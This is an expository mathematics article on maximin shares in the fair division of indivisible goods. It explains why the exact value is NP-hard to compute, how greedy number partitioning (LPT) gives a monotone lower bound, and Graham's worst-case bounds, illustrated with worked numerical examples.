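# Greedy number partitioning as a lower bound on maximin shares

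## What is a maximin share, and why use a lower bound for it?

The maximin share is a benchmark of fairness for dividing indivisible goods, such as the houses, cars and paintings in an estate. A person's maximin share (MMS) is the most value she can guarantee herself by sorting all the goods into as many bundles as there are people and keeping the worst bundle. Computing the MMS exactly is NP-hard. No known algorithm stays fast on all inputs as they grow, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Fair division procedures therefore often use a lower bound that is easy to compute. One such bound comes from greedy number partitioning, which takes the goods from most to least valuable and puts each into the bundle worth least so far. The MMS is at least the value of the least valuable bundle at the end.

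### Two shares of the same goods

The problem is to divide m goods among n people, called agents. Each agent assigns a non-negative value v(g) to each good g. Her valuation is additive if the value v(S) of any bundle S is the sum of v(g) over all g in S. This rules out goods that are worth more together than apart, such as two halves of a set of china. Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang (2018), in *Fair Enough*, defend additivity on the practical grounds that people find it hard to state values for combinations. On Spliddit, a fair-division website that two of them helped to build, users only spread a fixed pool of points over the single items.

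With an additive valuation v and the set M of all goods, the definition reads

MMS = max over all divisions (P₁, …, Pₙ) of M of min { v(P₁), …, v(Pₙ) }.

The inner minimum is the value of the worst bundle in a particular division. The outer maximum is the largest such value over all divisions of the goods into n bundles. The MMS depends only on the agent's own values and n, and it doubles if she doubles all her values, so using it doesn't require comparing one agent's values with another's.

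Suppose there are two agents and one of them values five goods at 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. She can split them into {8, 7} and {6, 5, 4}. Both bundles are worth 15, so her MMS is at least 15. It cannot be more, because the goods are worth 30 in total and two bundles cannot both be worth more than half of that.

In general, an agent's MMS never exceeds their proportional share, which is the total value of all goods divided by n (here 30/2 = 15). In any division, the n bundle values add up to the total, so the smallest is at most their average, which is the proportional share. The MMS is the smallest bundle value in the best division, so it has the same upper bound. The two are equal exactly when the goods can be split into n bundles of equal value.

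Often they do not. Here are the same five goods with more agents in the room:

| Agents | Proportional share | MMS | A division that attains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 15 | {8, 7}, {6, 5, 4} |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | {8}, {7, 4}, {6, 5} |
| 4 | 7.5 | 6 | {8}, {7}, {6}, {5, 4} |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | one good each |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | one bundle is empty |

With three agents and only five goods, some bundle must hold at most one good, and no good is worth more than 8.

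A very valuable good widens the gap between an agent's proportional share and her MMS. The survey *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three agents, one of whom values the goods at 20, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Her proportional share is about 10.7, but her MMS is 6, because her best partition leaves the big good by itself and splits the others into two pairs. If the big good were worth 40, her proportional share would rise above 17 and her MMS would still be 6. Much of the appeal of the MMS is that it doesn't rise with the value of such a good. When two people want a single painting, no allocation gives each of them half its value, so proportionality is impossible. The MMS of both is zero, so any allocation satisfies it.

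### Where the idea comes from

The maximin share comes from cut-and-choose, the old method in which one person divides and the other picks. A cautious divider makes the two parts as equal as she can, because she expects to get the worse one. Budish (2008), in *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, extended this idea to any number of people. An agent's maximin share is what she can guarantee herself as the divider when all the others are adversaries who choose before her. The paper appeared in a journal in 2011, and later authors date the concept to that year.

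Budish wanted a fair way to assign seats in business-school courses. He illustrated the maximin share with two students and four seats, which he named the big diamond, the small diamond, the pretty rock and the ugly rock. One student values them at 70, 25, 3 and 2, and nobody may take more than two. If she had to divide the seats into two pairs and let the other student choose a pair first, she would put the ugly rock with the big diamond and the pretty rock with the small one. That guarantees her at least 28, which is her maximin share. If the other student instead picks first from the undivided seats and takes both diamonds, she is left with 5. The maximin share gives a precise sense in which that outcome is unfair, though giving her the small diamond and the pretty rock would satisfy it.

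Budish credits the economist Hervé Moulin with a second interpretation of the maximin share, as a guarantee from behind a "thin veil of ignorance", where the agent knows her own tastes and the available goods but not what the others want. In the early 1990s Moulin had already proposed judging an agent's outcome against what she could get if everybody shared her preferences. Bouveret and Lemaître (2014), in *Characterizing Conflicts in Fair Division of Indivisible Goods Using a Scale of Criteria*, stated the version for additive values and called the underlying game "I cut, I choose last". They also explained why an agent might feel entitled to this much. If all the others had her tastes, some division would give her this value and leave nobody else with less, so there would be no reason to offer her less.

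### Why the exact value is hard to compute

Five goods can be divided into two bundles in 16 ways, and 40 goods in more than 500 billion. A method may not need to try every division, but Bouveret and Lemaître's proof gives strong reason to think that no method is fast in every case.

The proof starts from the Partition problem, which is to decide whether whole numbers s₁, …, sₘ with total 2L can be split into two groups that each sum to L. Partition is NP-complete, so it has a polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input) only if P = NP. Turn each number into a good of that value, and let two agents share the goods. The MMS is at most the proportional share, L, and it equals L exactly when an even split exists, because any other split leaves one bundle worth less than L. So anyone who could compute the MMS in polynomial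 time could also solve Partition in polynomial time, by checking whether the MMS equals L. The argument extends to more agents by adding one good worth L for each extra agent.

The running example is a Partition instance with the answer yes. If its two largest values each increase by one, the values become 9, 8, 6, 5 and 4, and the answer becomes no. The total is now 32, but no group of these numbers adds up to 16. The best division is {9, 6} and {8, 5, 4}, so the MMS is 15. The proportional share has risen from 15 to 16 while the MMS has stayed at 15, which can't be determined from the total alone.

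How hard it is to compute a maximin share depends on the number of bundles and the size of the values. With two bundles and small whole-number values, the problem is easy in practice, because one can go through the goods in turn and keep a table of all the sums reachable so far. The table becomes unmanageable only when the values have many digits, so the problem is called weakly NP-hard. Gupta and Seetharaman (2026), in *The Existence of Maximin Share Allocations is $\Delta_2^P$-complete*, recount earlier work on agents with identical values, for whom finding a fair allocation amounts to finding one agent's best division. This is weakly NP-hard with two agents and strongly NP-hard when the number of agents can grow, which means it stays hard even when the values are small.

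Gupta and Seetharaman also show that even checking whether a given allocation meets every agent's MMS is co-NP-complete. We can show that an agent got less than her MMS by producing one division in which every bundle is worth more to her than what she got. Showing that she got at least her MMS requires ruling out every such division, and nobody knows a short way to do that in general.

### The same problem in machine scheduling

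Computing an MMS is equivalent to a scheduling problem in which the goods are jobs, their values are running times and the bundles are identical machines. The value of a bundle is the time at which its machine finishes, so the worst bundle corresponds to the machine that finishes first. The goal is to schedule the jobs so that this machine finishes as late as possible. With jobs of 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 hours, two machines can both run for 15 hours.

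Scheduling jobs so that the first machine to finish does so as late as possible has an application in aircraft maintenance. Each engine needs a working copy of some part, the spares have different lifetimes, and the airline wants to keep all the engines running for as long as it can. Deuermeyer, Friesen and Langston (1982), in *Scheduling to Maximize the Minimum Processor Finish Time in a Multiprocessor System*, studied this problem nearly thirty years before Budish's article appeared and analysed the worst case of the greedy algorithm for it. Woeginger (1997), in *A Polynomial-Time Approximation Scheme for Maximizing the Minimum Machine Completion-Time*, later found a family of algorithms that come within any chosen fraction ε of the optimum, each in polynomial time once ε is fixed. Fair-division researchers adopted his result unchanged. As Amanatidis, Markakis and colleagues (2018) point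 out in *Approximation Algorithms for Computing Maximin Share Allocations*, computing an agent's maximin share is the same problem, because the machines correspond to n agents who all have her valuation.

Most of the theorems about the greedy value are in scheduling papers, where the greedy algorithm is called LPT, for "longest processing time first". These papers usually write m for the number of machines and n for the number of jobs, which swaps the letters used here, so a scheduling theorem about m machines is a theorem about n agents.

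### What a lower bound is good for

The MMS is a maximum over all divisions, so any one division puts a floor under it. If an agent writes down bundles P₁, …, Pₙ, by whatever method, then

min { v(P₁), …, v(Pₙ) } ≤ MMS.

In the running example, she might choose the division {8, 4} and {7, 6, 5}, whose bundles are worth 12 and 18, and she would then know that her MMS is at least 12. With {8, 6} and {7, 5, 4}, she would know that it is at least 14. A poor division gives a looser lower bound, but never one above her MMS. Her proportional share, 30/2 = 15, is an upper bound. The second division therefore tells her, without solving a hard problem, that her MMS is between 14 and 15 and that her lower bound is at least 14/15 of it.

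An estimate is a different sort of thing. It aims to be close, and it may miss on either side. An agent who used her proportional share as a guess at her MMS would be right for the goods worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, and one unit too high for those worth 9, 8, 6, 5 and 4. One unit sounds harmless. But suppose both agents hold the second set of values and a procedure promises each of them 16. It cannot keep the promise, since no division into 16 and 16 exists. Had it promised 14 to each, it could have kept its word with room to spare. Whenever all n agents share one valuation, a procedure can give each of them a value t if t is at most the MMS, and it cannot if t is any larger. An underestimate makes for a weaker promise and an overestimate, however slight, may make for an impossible one. (Agents with different valuations bring a further difficulty, because there are cases in which no allocation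 gives all of them their exact maximin shares.)

Published algorithms account for this asymmetry by using lower bounds. The main procedure of Amanatidis, Markakis and colleagues starts by running Woeginger's scheme once for each agent, which gives a number that is at most her MMS and below it by at most a chosen fraction. *Ordinal Maximin Share Approximation for Goods* (Hosseini, Searns and Segal-Halevi, 2021) goes further and presents an algorithm for a generalised form of the MMS that takes lower bounds as its input. Given the bounds, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, whereas computing the exact values is NP-hard. In the paper's simulations, the bounds come from a simple greedy algorithm.

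However, a lower bound is not enough to establish that an agent has received her maximin share. If her bound is 14 and she receives goods worth 14, her maximin share may still be higher. Checking this requires an upper bound, such as the proportional share. Someone who gets half of her proportional share has at least half of her MMS. Amanatidis, Markakis and colleagues use this inequality to prove that a simpler algorithm of theirs gives every agent at least half of her MMS.

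A lower bound can be too low to be useful. If an agent puts all five goods in one bundle and leaves the other empty, she shows only that her MMS is at least zero. To get a useful bound, she needs to find a fairly even division without the exhaustive search that makes the exact MMS impractical to compute.

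## How does the greedy algorithm work, and what does its output guarantee?

The greedy algorithm takes as input one agent's values for m goods and a number n of bundles. It goes through the goods once and never moves a good after placing it.

1. Sort the goods from most to least valuable.
2. Open n empty bundles, each worth 0.
3. Put the next good in the bundle that is worth least at that moment. If several bundles tie, pick any of them.
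4. Repeat step 3 until no goods are left.
5. Return the value of the least valuable bundle.

The algorithm returns the greedy value, written L below. The bundles divide all the goods, so L is at most the MMS. The choice among tied bundles in step 3 does not affect L, because the list of bundle values afterwards is the same whichever one receives the good.

Sorting the m goods takes on the order of m log m steps. To place them, a program can keep the n bundles in a priority queue, a data structure that finds and updates its smallest entry in about log n steps. Wayne's lecture slides, *Approximation Algorithms*, give a running time of O(m log n) for the placements, though they use m for machines and n for jobs, the reverse of the notation here. Sedgewick and Wayne's textbook program, *LPT.java*, consists of little more than the sort and the queue. With 40 goods and two bundles, the algorithm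 takes a few hundred steps.

### The five goods again

With two bundles and goods worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, the bundle values develop like this:

| Good placed | First bundle | Second bundle |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 6 | 8 | 13 |
| 5 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 17 | 13 |

The result is {8, 5, 4} and {7, 6}, so the greedy value is 13, while the MMS is 15. The only division that reaches 15 puts the 8 and the 7 together. The greedy algorithm can't find it because it puts the 7 in the other bundle, which is still empty.

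With three bundles, the algorithm puts the 8, the 7 and the 6 in separate bundles, then adds the 5 to the 6 and the 4 to the 7. The bundles are worth 8, 11 and 11, so the greedy value is 8, which equals the MMS. The two values are also equal for four, five and six agents, so two agents are the only case in the earlier table where the greedy value is below the MMS.

The placement rule works on goods in any order, and scheduling researchers call this general version list scheduling. Feeding in the five goods from least to most valuable gives {4, 6, 8} and {5, 7}, with a smallest bundle of 12. But the order 8, 6, 5, 7, 4 gives {8, 7} and {6, 5, 4}, which is optimal. Some order always attains the MMS. We can construct one from a best division by repeatedly feeding in a good that belongs to whichever bundle is currently smallest. If that bundle is already complete, every bundle is worth at least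 the MMS and the remaining goods can go anywhere. Finding such an order is therefore as hard as computing the MMS. Descending order is easy to produce, and it gives the final bundles a property that other orders don't.

### How uneven the bundles can be

Take any bundle P in the final division, and let g be the last good that went into it. Just before g arrived, P was the smallest bundle, so P without g was worth no more than any other bundle at that moment. Bundles only gain goods after that. So P without g is worth no more than any bundle at the end, including the smallest:

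v(P) − v(g) ≤ L.

Wayne uses the same step to bound the largest bundle, in an argument that goes back to the mathematician Ronald Graham in 1966. It doesn't depend on the order of the goods. If they arrive in descending order, however, g is also the least valuable good in P, so taking out any other good h removes at least as much value:

v(P) − v(h) ≤ v(P) − v(g) ≤ L for every good h in P.

In other words, removing any one good from any bundle leaves goods worth at most L. In the two-bundle run, the larger bundle is {8, 5, 4}. Removing the 4 leaves exactly 13, and removing the 5 or the 8 instead leaves less. Ascending order does not guarantee this. It produced {4, 6, 8} and {5, 7}, and removing the 4 from the first bundle leaves 14, which is more than the second bundle's value of 12.

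In fair division this property is called envy-freeness up to any good (EFX). An allocation is EFX if no agent would prefer another's bundle to her own after any single good is removed from the other's bundle. If n agents all have the same valuation and each takes one of the greedy bundles, the allocation is EFX. Plaut and Roughgarden's *Almost Envy-Freeness with General Valuations* (2017) contains a more general theorem for agents who rank the goods in the same order but may value them differently. Their algorithm hands out the goods in descending order of value, each to an agent whom nobody envies. When the valuations are identical, an agent with the smallest bundle is one whom nobody envies, so the algorithm reduces to the greedy one.

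### A lower bound from three numbers

The inequality v(P) − v(g) ≤ L also limits how far L can fall below the proportional share. Write V for the total value of all goods and v₁ for the value of the largest. The smallest bundle is worth L, and each of the other n − 1 bundles is worth at most L plus its last good, hence at most L + v₁. Adding up all the bundles gives

V ≤ L + (n − 1)(L + v₁) = nL + (n − 1)v₁,

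and therefore

L ≥ V/n − ((n − 1)/n) · v₁.

The first term on the right, V/n, is the proportional share, which is at least the MMS. So the greedy value is below the MMS by at most (n − 1)/n times the value of the largest good. For the five goods, which total 30, the bound compares with the true numbers as follows:

| Agents | Bound on L | Greedy value | MMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
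| 3 | 4.7 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | −1.7 | 0 | 0 |

The bound is strong when each good is worth little compared with the proportional share. Suppose ten agents share a thousand goods with a total value of 600, and no good is worth more than 1. The proportional share is 60 and L is at least 59.1, so L is at least 98.5% of the MMS. More generally, if no good is worth more than a fraction ε of the proportional share, L is at least (1 − ε) times the MMS.

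The bound is zero or negative once the largest good is worth at least V/(n − 1). With five agents and a total value of 30, that threshold is 7.5. No formula that uses only the number of agents, the total value and the value of the largest good can guarantee a positive MMS in these cases. For example, four goods worth 8, 8, 7 and 7 total 30, but five agents who share them have an MMS of zero because at least one agent gets nothing.

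A single valuable good is enough to empty the bound. Li, Moulin and colleagues (2023), in *On Hill's Worst-Case Guarantee for Indivisible Bads*, describe the extreme case as "one diamond and several worthless rocks". In the earlier example with three agents and goods worth 20, 3, 3, 3 and 3, the bound is about −2.7. The greedy algorithm itself copes well and returns 6, the full MMS. (A sharper analysis shows that L is at least three quarters of the MMS on every input.)

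In such cases, we can get a useful bound by deleting a good that ends up alone in its bundle, along with the bundle. The algorithm would place the remaining goods among the remaining bundles exactly as before, so L is the smaller of the deleted good's value and the greedy value of what is left. In the example, deleting the good worth 20 leaves four goods worth 3 each for two bundles. The bound for these is 6 − 1.5 = 4.5, so L is at least 4.5.

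One can also bound the MMS without using an algorithm. In 1987 Hill asked how low the MMS can be, given only the number of agents and the largest good's fraction of the total. Li and colleagues answer the corresponding question for chores, where the aim is to keep the largest bundle small. With two bundles, the questions are equivalent because shrinking the larger bundle enlarges the smaller one. Li and colleagues also give bounds for when the number of objects is known. For five objects and two bundles, if the largest object is a fraction α of the total, with α between 1/5 and 3/11, the larger bundle in the best division is at most ¾(1 − α) of the total.

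In the running example α is 8/30, so the larger bundle is at most 16.5 and the MMS is at least 13.5. The worst case is one good worth 8 and four worth 5.5 each. The bound of 13.5 is higher than the greedy value of 13, even though the formula doesn't use the values of the four smaller goods. But for goods worth 8, 8, 8, 3 and 3, the formula again gives 13.5, while the greedy value is 14. Both numbers are lower bounds on the MMS, so an agent can compute both and keep the larger.

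### Raising a value never lowers the greedy value

If an agent raises her value for one good, her MMS cannot fall, since every bundle in every division is worth at least as much as before. This is less clear for the greedy value, because changing one good's value can send all the later goods to different bundles, and an individual bundle's value may fall. Segal-Halevi (2021), in *On Monotonicity of Number-Partitioning Algorithms*, gives the example of goods worth 18, 10, 6 and 4. The greedy algorithm returns {18} and {10, 6, 4}, worth 18 and 20. If the 6 is raised to 9, it returns {18, 4} and {10, 9}, worth 22 and 19. The second bundle's value drops from 20 to 19, but the smallest bundle value rises from 18 to 19.

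When some jobs have to wait for others to finish, list scheduling can have "anomalies", in which every job becomes shorter but the last machine finishes later. Segal-Halevi could not find in the literature whether this also happens when no job has to wait, which is the case that matters for dividing goods, and he proved that it does not. He calls an algorithm value-monotone if raising input values never lowers the smallest or largest sum, and he showed that both list scheduling and the greedy algorithm have this property.

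The proof compares two runs, one with the old values and one with a single value raised. Here are the bundle values in his example, with the smaller one first:

| After placing | Old values | New values |
|---|---|---|
| first good (18) | 0, 18 | 0, 18 |
| second good (10) | 10, 18 | 10, 18 |
| third good (6 or 9) | 16, 18 | 18, 19 |
| fourth good (4) | 18, 20 | 19, 22 |

In every row, the smaller new value is at least the smaller old value, and the larger new value is at least the larger old value. The proof shows that this always holds, for any number of bundles.

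Suppose first that the raised good keeps its place in the order. The two runs are identical until that good, which goes into the same bundle in both and makes that bundle worth more in the new run. Every new bundle is then worth at least its old counterpart. This remains true if we sort each run's bundles from smallest to largest and pair them by position, because if k new bundles are worth at most t, then so are their k old counterparts, and so the k-th smallest old value is at most the k-th smallest new one. Each later good has the same value in both runs and joins the smallest bundle in each, so it adds equally to both bundles in the first pair and leaves the other pairs unchanged. Every new bundle is still worth at least its old partner, and re-sorting preserves this for the same reason. When the goods run out, the smallest new bundle is therefore worth at least the smallest old one.

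A raised good may also overtake others in the sorted order. In that case, we can split the increase into steps, each of which stops when the good's value equals that of the next good above it. Swapping two goods of equal value doesn't change any bundle's value, so the argument applies to each step separately.

Segal-Halevi leaves open whether the sums behave as one would expect when the number of bundles changes, but the same comparison answers this for the smallest bundle. A run with n bundles is equivalent to a run with n + 1 bundles in which one starts out so valuable that it never receives anything. At the start, the sum in every position is at least as large as in a run with n + 1 empty bundles, and this remains true throughout. Adding an agent therefore never raises the greedy value, just as it never raises the MMS.

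### An algorithm without this property

MultiFit, which Coffman, Garey and Johnson published in 1978, also divides numbers into n bundles, but aims to keep the largest bundle small. It fixes a capacity and runs first-fit decreasing, which fills one bundle at a time by going through the remaining numbers from large to small and taking each one that still fits. MultiFit then searches for the smallest capacity at which n bundles hold everything.

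Segal-Halevi adapts an example from the 1978 paper, with three bundles and the numbers 44, 24, 24, 22, 21, 17, 8, 8, 6 and 6. With a capacity of 60, all the numbers fit, in three bundles that each sum to exactly 60. If the 17 is lowered to 16, it fits beside the 44, where the 17 did not, and takes the space that the two 8s had used. The 8s then go into the other bundles, and one of the 6s no longer fits, so MultiFit has to raise the capacity to 62.

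| | Bundle values with 17 | Bundle values with 16 |
|---|---|---|
| MultiFit | 60, 60, 60 | 60, 62, 57 |
| Greedy | 61, 60, 59 | 60, 60, 59 |

Reducing one number has made MultiFit's largest bundle larger. On the same inputs, the greedy algorithm's largest bundle shrinks from 61 to 60 and its smallest stays at 59. MultiFit divides the inputs more evenly than the greedy algorithm when the number is 17, so a monotone algorithm is not always the more accurate one.

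This behaviour weakens a guarantee in *A Reduction from Chores Allocation to Job Scheduling* (Huang and Segal-Halevi, 2023). They divide chores with a version of first-fit decreasing in which each agent has her own capacity, and they want the capacities to be as small as possible. The natural method is binary search, which lowers the capacity after a success and raises it after a failure. But first-fit decreasing can succeed at one capacity and fail at a slightly larger one, so the search may settle on the wrong capacity. In general, their polynomial-time algorithm therefore guarantees each agent a cost of at most 13/11 + ε times her maximin share, for any chosen ε > 0, rather than 13/11 exactly. For three agents, they prove that the anomaly does not arise at the capacities they need, so the ε disappears.

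### Why this matters for reported values

A fair-division procedure has only the values that agents report. Suppose it computes each agent's greedy value from her report and promises her a bundle worth at least that much. Because the greedy value is monotone, an agent who raises her reported value for a good is never promised less as a result. Monotonicity also helps an agent who is unsure of her values. If she puts the two best of the five goods at 8 to 9 and 7 to 8, she can run the algorithm once with the low values and once with the high ones. The results are 13 and 14, so every combination in between gives a greedy value in that range.

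Babaioff and Feige (2022), in *Fair Shares*, connect monotonicity with the incentive to report honestly. In their setting, an agent reports her values, and the procedure may give her any bundle worth at least her share according to that report. A cautious agent considers the true value of the worst bundle she could receive. They call a share self-maximizing if reporting honestly always maximizes that value, and they prove that every self-maximizing share is monotone. So if the greedy value were not monotone, some agent could get a better guarantee by misreporting.

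Monotonicity doesn't prove that honesty is always best, because the theorem holds in only one direction. Babaioff and Feige illustrate the risk with a share defined much like the greedy value. It is the value of the least valuable bundle that a certain approximation algorithm returns when all agents have the same valuation. In their example, one of two agents values four goods at 9, 5, 5 and 1. If she is honest, she may receive only the good worth 9. If she reports 6, 5, 5 and 4, she is certain of at least 10. With the greedy value she has no reason to lie in this case, since her honest values already produce {9, 1} and {5, 5} and guarantee her 10.

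On any input, an agent who misreports her values can raise her guarantee from L to at most her MMS, a gain of less than the value of her favourite good. Whatever she reports, the algorithm divides the goods into n bundles that each satisfy the greedy promise according to her report. By her true values, the worst of these bundles is worth at most her MMS, because that is true of every division into n bundles.

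## What did Graham prove about the largest bundle?

Ronald Graham studied how to make the largest bundle as small as possible, which is the opposite of the aim behind the maximin share. If the goods are computing tasks and the bundles are processors, the value of the largest bundle is the time until the last processor finishes. T is the smallest value that any division can give its largest bundle, and H is the value of the largest bundle in the division an algorithm returns. For two bundles and goods worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, T is 15, while the greedy division {8, 5, 4} and {7, 6} has H = 17. H is never less than T, and Graham's theorems limit how much greater it can be.

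### Goods in any order

The first theorem concerns list scheduling, which places the goods in whatever order they come. In *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, Graham (1966) studied computers on which some tasks have to wait for others. Under that condition, adding a processor can make the whole set of tasks take longer. He proved that changing the order, shortening tasks, removing some waiting requirements, and using n′ processors instead of n can together lengthen the computation by at most a factor of 1 + (n − 1)/n′. If only the order changes, then n′ = n and the bound is 2 − 1/n.

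For goods, where nothing has to wait, there is a short proof that H is at most (2 − 1/n)·T. Let g be the last good that went into the largest bundle. That bundle was the smallest one just before g arrived, so all n bundles were then worth at least H − v(g). Counting g as well, the total value V of all goods is at least n(H − v(g)) + v(g), which rearranges to

H ≤ V/n + (1 − 1/n) · v(g).

In any division, the largest bundle is worth at least the average, V/n, and at least v(g), because some bundle must contain g. So neither V/n nor v(g) can exceed T, and replacing both with T gives the theorem.

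No smaller factor would work. Lenstra and Shmoys (2020), in their unfinished textbook *Elements of Scheduling*, give an example for every n: n(n − 1) goods worth 1, followed by one good worth n. List scheduling puts n − 1 small goods in each bundle and then adds the large good to one of them, so H = 2n − 1. The best division puts the large good in its own bundle and spreads the small goods evenly over the others, so T = n. With two bundles, for example, the goods are worth 1, 1 and 2, and the largest bundle is worth 3 under list scheduling but 2 under the best division.

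### Goods in descending order

List scheduling does badly in that example because the most valuable good comes last. The displayed inequality shows that nothing else can go badly wrong, since H exceeds the average by less than the value of the last good in the largest bundle. If the goods arrive in descending order, as they do in the greedy algorithm, that good is the least valuable one in its bundle. Graham found that H is then at most

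(4/3 − 1/(3n)) · T.

Graham announced this at the end of the 1966 paper and promised a proof, which he published in *Bounds on Multiprocessing Timing Anomalies* (1969). The factor is 7/6 for two bundles and 11/9 for three, and it approaches 4/3 as the number of bundles grows.

The argument below follows Lenstra and Shmoys, with some steps shortened. Let g again be the last good in the largest greedy bundle. Deleting all goods that arrive after g leaves H the same, because none of them went into the largest bundle, and it cannot raise T. So we only need to prove the bound when g is the last good to arrive, and hence the least valuable.

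Suppose first that g is worth at most T/3. Then the inequality gives

H ≤ T + (1 − 1/n) · T/3 = (4/3 − 1/(3n)) · T,

and the proof is complete.

Now suppose that g is worth more than T/3. Every good is then worth more than T/3, and the greedy algorithm is optimal. Any three goods are worth more than T together, so a best division has at most two goods in each bundle, and there are at most 2n goods. Let the goods be numbered from most to least valuable. The folded division puts goods 1 to n in separate bundles, then adds good n + 1 to good n, good n + 2 to good n − 1, and so on.

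The folded division is optimal. If its largest bundle is a single good, no division can do better, because that good has to go somewhere. Otherwise its largest bundle is a pair, good i and good 2n + 1 − i for some i. Suppose every bundle in a best division were worth less than this pair. Then none of the goods 1 to i could share a bundle with any of the first 2n + 1 − i goods, because the two would be worth at least as much as the pair. So goods 1 to i would occupy i different bundles, and goods i + 1 to 2n + 1 − i would have to fit in the other n − i bundles. But there are 2n + 1 − 2i of these goods, and those bundles have room for only 2n − 2i.

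The greedy algorithm also produces the folded division. It could produce a different one only if, at some point, a bundle with two goods were worth no more than the single good x that is due to receive a partner. Two goods are together worth more than 2T/3, so x would be too. Then x and its partner would together be worth more than T, which is impossible because the folded division is optimal. So in this case H = T.

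In the running example, T/3 is 5 and the last good in the largest bundle is worth 4, so the first case applies. Graham's factor gives an upper bound of 17.5 on H. The inequality that uses the last good's value gives 15 + 4/2 = 17, which is the value the greedy algorithm returns.

### The worst case

Graham's factor is the best possible for every n, as we can see with two goods of each value 2n − 1, 2n − 2, …, n + 1 and three goods worth n.

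For two bundles, the items are worth 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. The greedy algorithm puts a 3 and then a 2 in each bundle, so both are worth 5, and the last 2 raises one of them to 7. Dividing the items into {3, 3} and {2, 2, 2} would make both bundles worth 6, so the greedy algorithm's largest bundle is 7/6 of the optimum.

For three bundles, the goods are 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3:

| Good placed | First bundle | Second bundle | Third bundle |
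|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 8 |

The best division is {5, 4}, {5, 4} and {3, 3, 3}, with 9 in each bundle, so the ratio is 11/9. In general, after greedy places 2n goods, every bundle is worth 3n − 1, and the last good raises one of them to 4n − 1. The best division keeps the three goods worth n together and pairs the others so that every bundle is worth 3n. The ratio is therefore (4n − 1)/(3n), which equals Graham's factor.

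The greedy algorithm balances the first 2n goods perfectly here, so the last good unbalances whichever bundle receives it. Della Croce and Scatamacchia (2018), in *Longest Processing Time rule for identical parallel machines revisited*, show that with three or more bundles, Graham's ratio is attainable only with exactly 2n + 1 goods, three of them in the largest bundle and two in each of the others. Their variant runs the greedy algorithm as usual, then again with the last good placed first, and a third time with that good and the ones just above it bundled together at the start. Keeping the best of the three results lowers the factor to 4/3 − 1/(3(n − 1)) for three or more bundles, and to 9/8 for two. In the running example, the third run starts with {6, 5, 4} and so finds the best division.

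### Counting the goods in the largest bundle

Coffman and Sethi refined Graham's theorem in 1976 by taking into account the number of goods in the largest greedy bundle. If it contains k goods, with k at least 3, then according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *LPT sequencing*, H is at most

((k + 1)/k − 1/(kn)) · T.

For k = 3 this is Graham's bound. With ten bundles, the largest one exceeds T by at most the following amounts:

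| Goods in the largest bundle | Largest possible excess over T |
|---|---|
| 3 | 30% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.9% |

Chen's *A note on LPT scheduling* (1993) derives both Graham's bound and Coffman and Sethi's from a single property of greedy divisions, and corrects a flaw in the 1976 version. As Della Croce and Scatamacchia state it, the property is that the k-th good to enter any bundle is worth at most T/k. The case k = 3 is part of the folding argument above, where no bundle receives a third good as long as all goods are worth more than T/3. If the largest bundle has k goods, its last good is therefore worth at most T/k, and putting this into the inequality for H gives Coffman and Sethi's bound. If the largest bundle has only two goods, a separate bound of 4/3 − 1/(3(n − 1)) applies. For two bundles this bound equals 1, so the greedy division is optimal.

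Coffman and Sethi's bound can be computed only after the algorithm has run, because k depends on the division it returns. Finding k then only requires counting the goods in one bundle, and when there are many goods per bundle, the bound is much better than Graham's general factor. *A note on the Coffman–Sethi bound for LPT scheduling* (Blocher and Sevastyanov, 2015) tightened the bound further.

### Why this does not settle the smallest bundle

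If the largest bundle exceeds the average by some amount, the other bundles together fall short of it by the same amount. One could try to use this to turn Graham's theorem into a lower bound on the greedy value L, the value of the smallest bundle.

Suppose the goods can be divided perfectly evenly, with every bundle worth 1. Then T and the MMS are both 1 and the goods are worth n in total. By Graham's theorem, no greedy bundle is worth more than 4/3 − 1/(3n). The n − 1 bundles other than the smallest are together worth at most n − 1 times that, and the smallest has the rest:

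L ≥ n − (n − 1)(4/3 − 1/(3n)).

For comparison, the last column of this table shows the value of the greedy algorithm's smallest bundle in Graham's worst case, with the values rescaled so that the MMS is 1.

| Bundles | Largest is at most | Smallest is at least | Smallest in Graham's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 11/9 | 5/9 | 8/9 |
| 4 | 5/4 | 1/4 | 11/12 |
| 5 | 19/15 | −1/15 | 14/15 |

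The two columns agree for two bundles. The lower bound is already poor for three bundles, and for five or more it is negative, so it gives no information.

The subtraction gives such a weak bound because it counts every other bundle at the largest value Graham's theorem permits, and greedy bundles can't all be that large at once. With three bundles, the smallest could be worth 5/9 only if the other two were worth 11/9 each. Removing the last good added to a greedy bundle leaves at most the value of the smallest bundle, so the last good in each of those two would be worth at least 6/9. Any other good in the same bundle would be worth at least as much, but at most 5/9 of value remains. Each of the two bundles would therefore be a single good worth 11/9, which is impossible because no good can be worth more than 1 if the goods fit into bundles worth 1 each.

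In Graham's worst case, one bundle has all the excess and the other n − 1 share the shortfall, so the smallest bundle's loss shrinks as n grows. Other sets of goods are worse for the smallest bundle, so Graham's example doesn't give its worst-case ratio either. *The exact LPT-bound for maximizing the minimum completion time* (1992) gives the exact ratio as (3n − 1)/(4n − 2). For three bundles this is 4/5, between the 5/9 and the 8/9 in the table.

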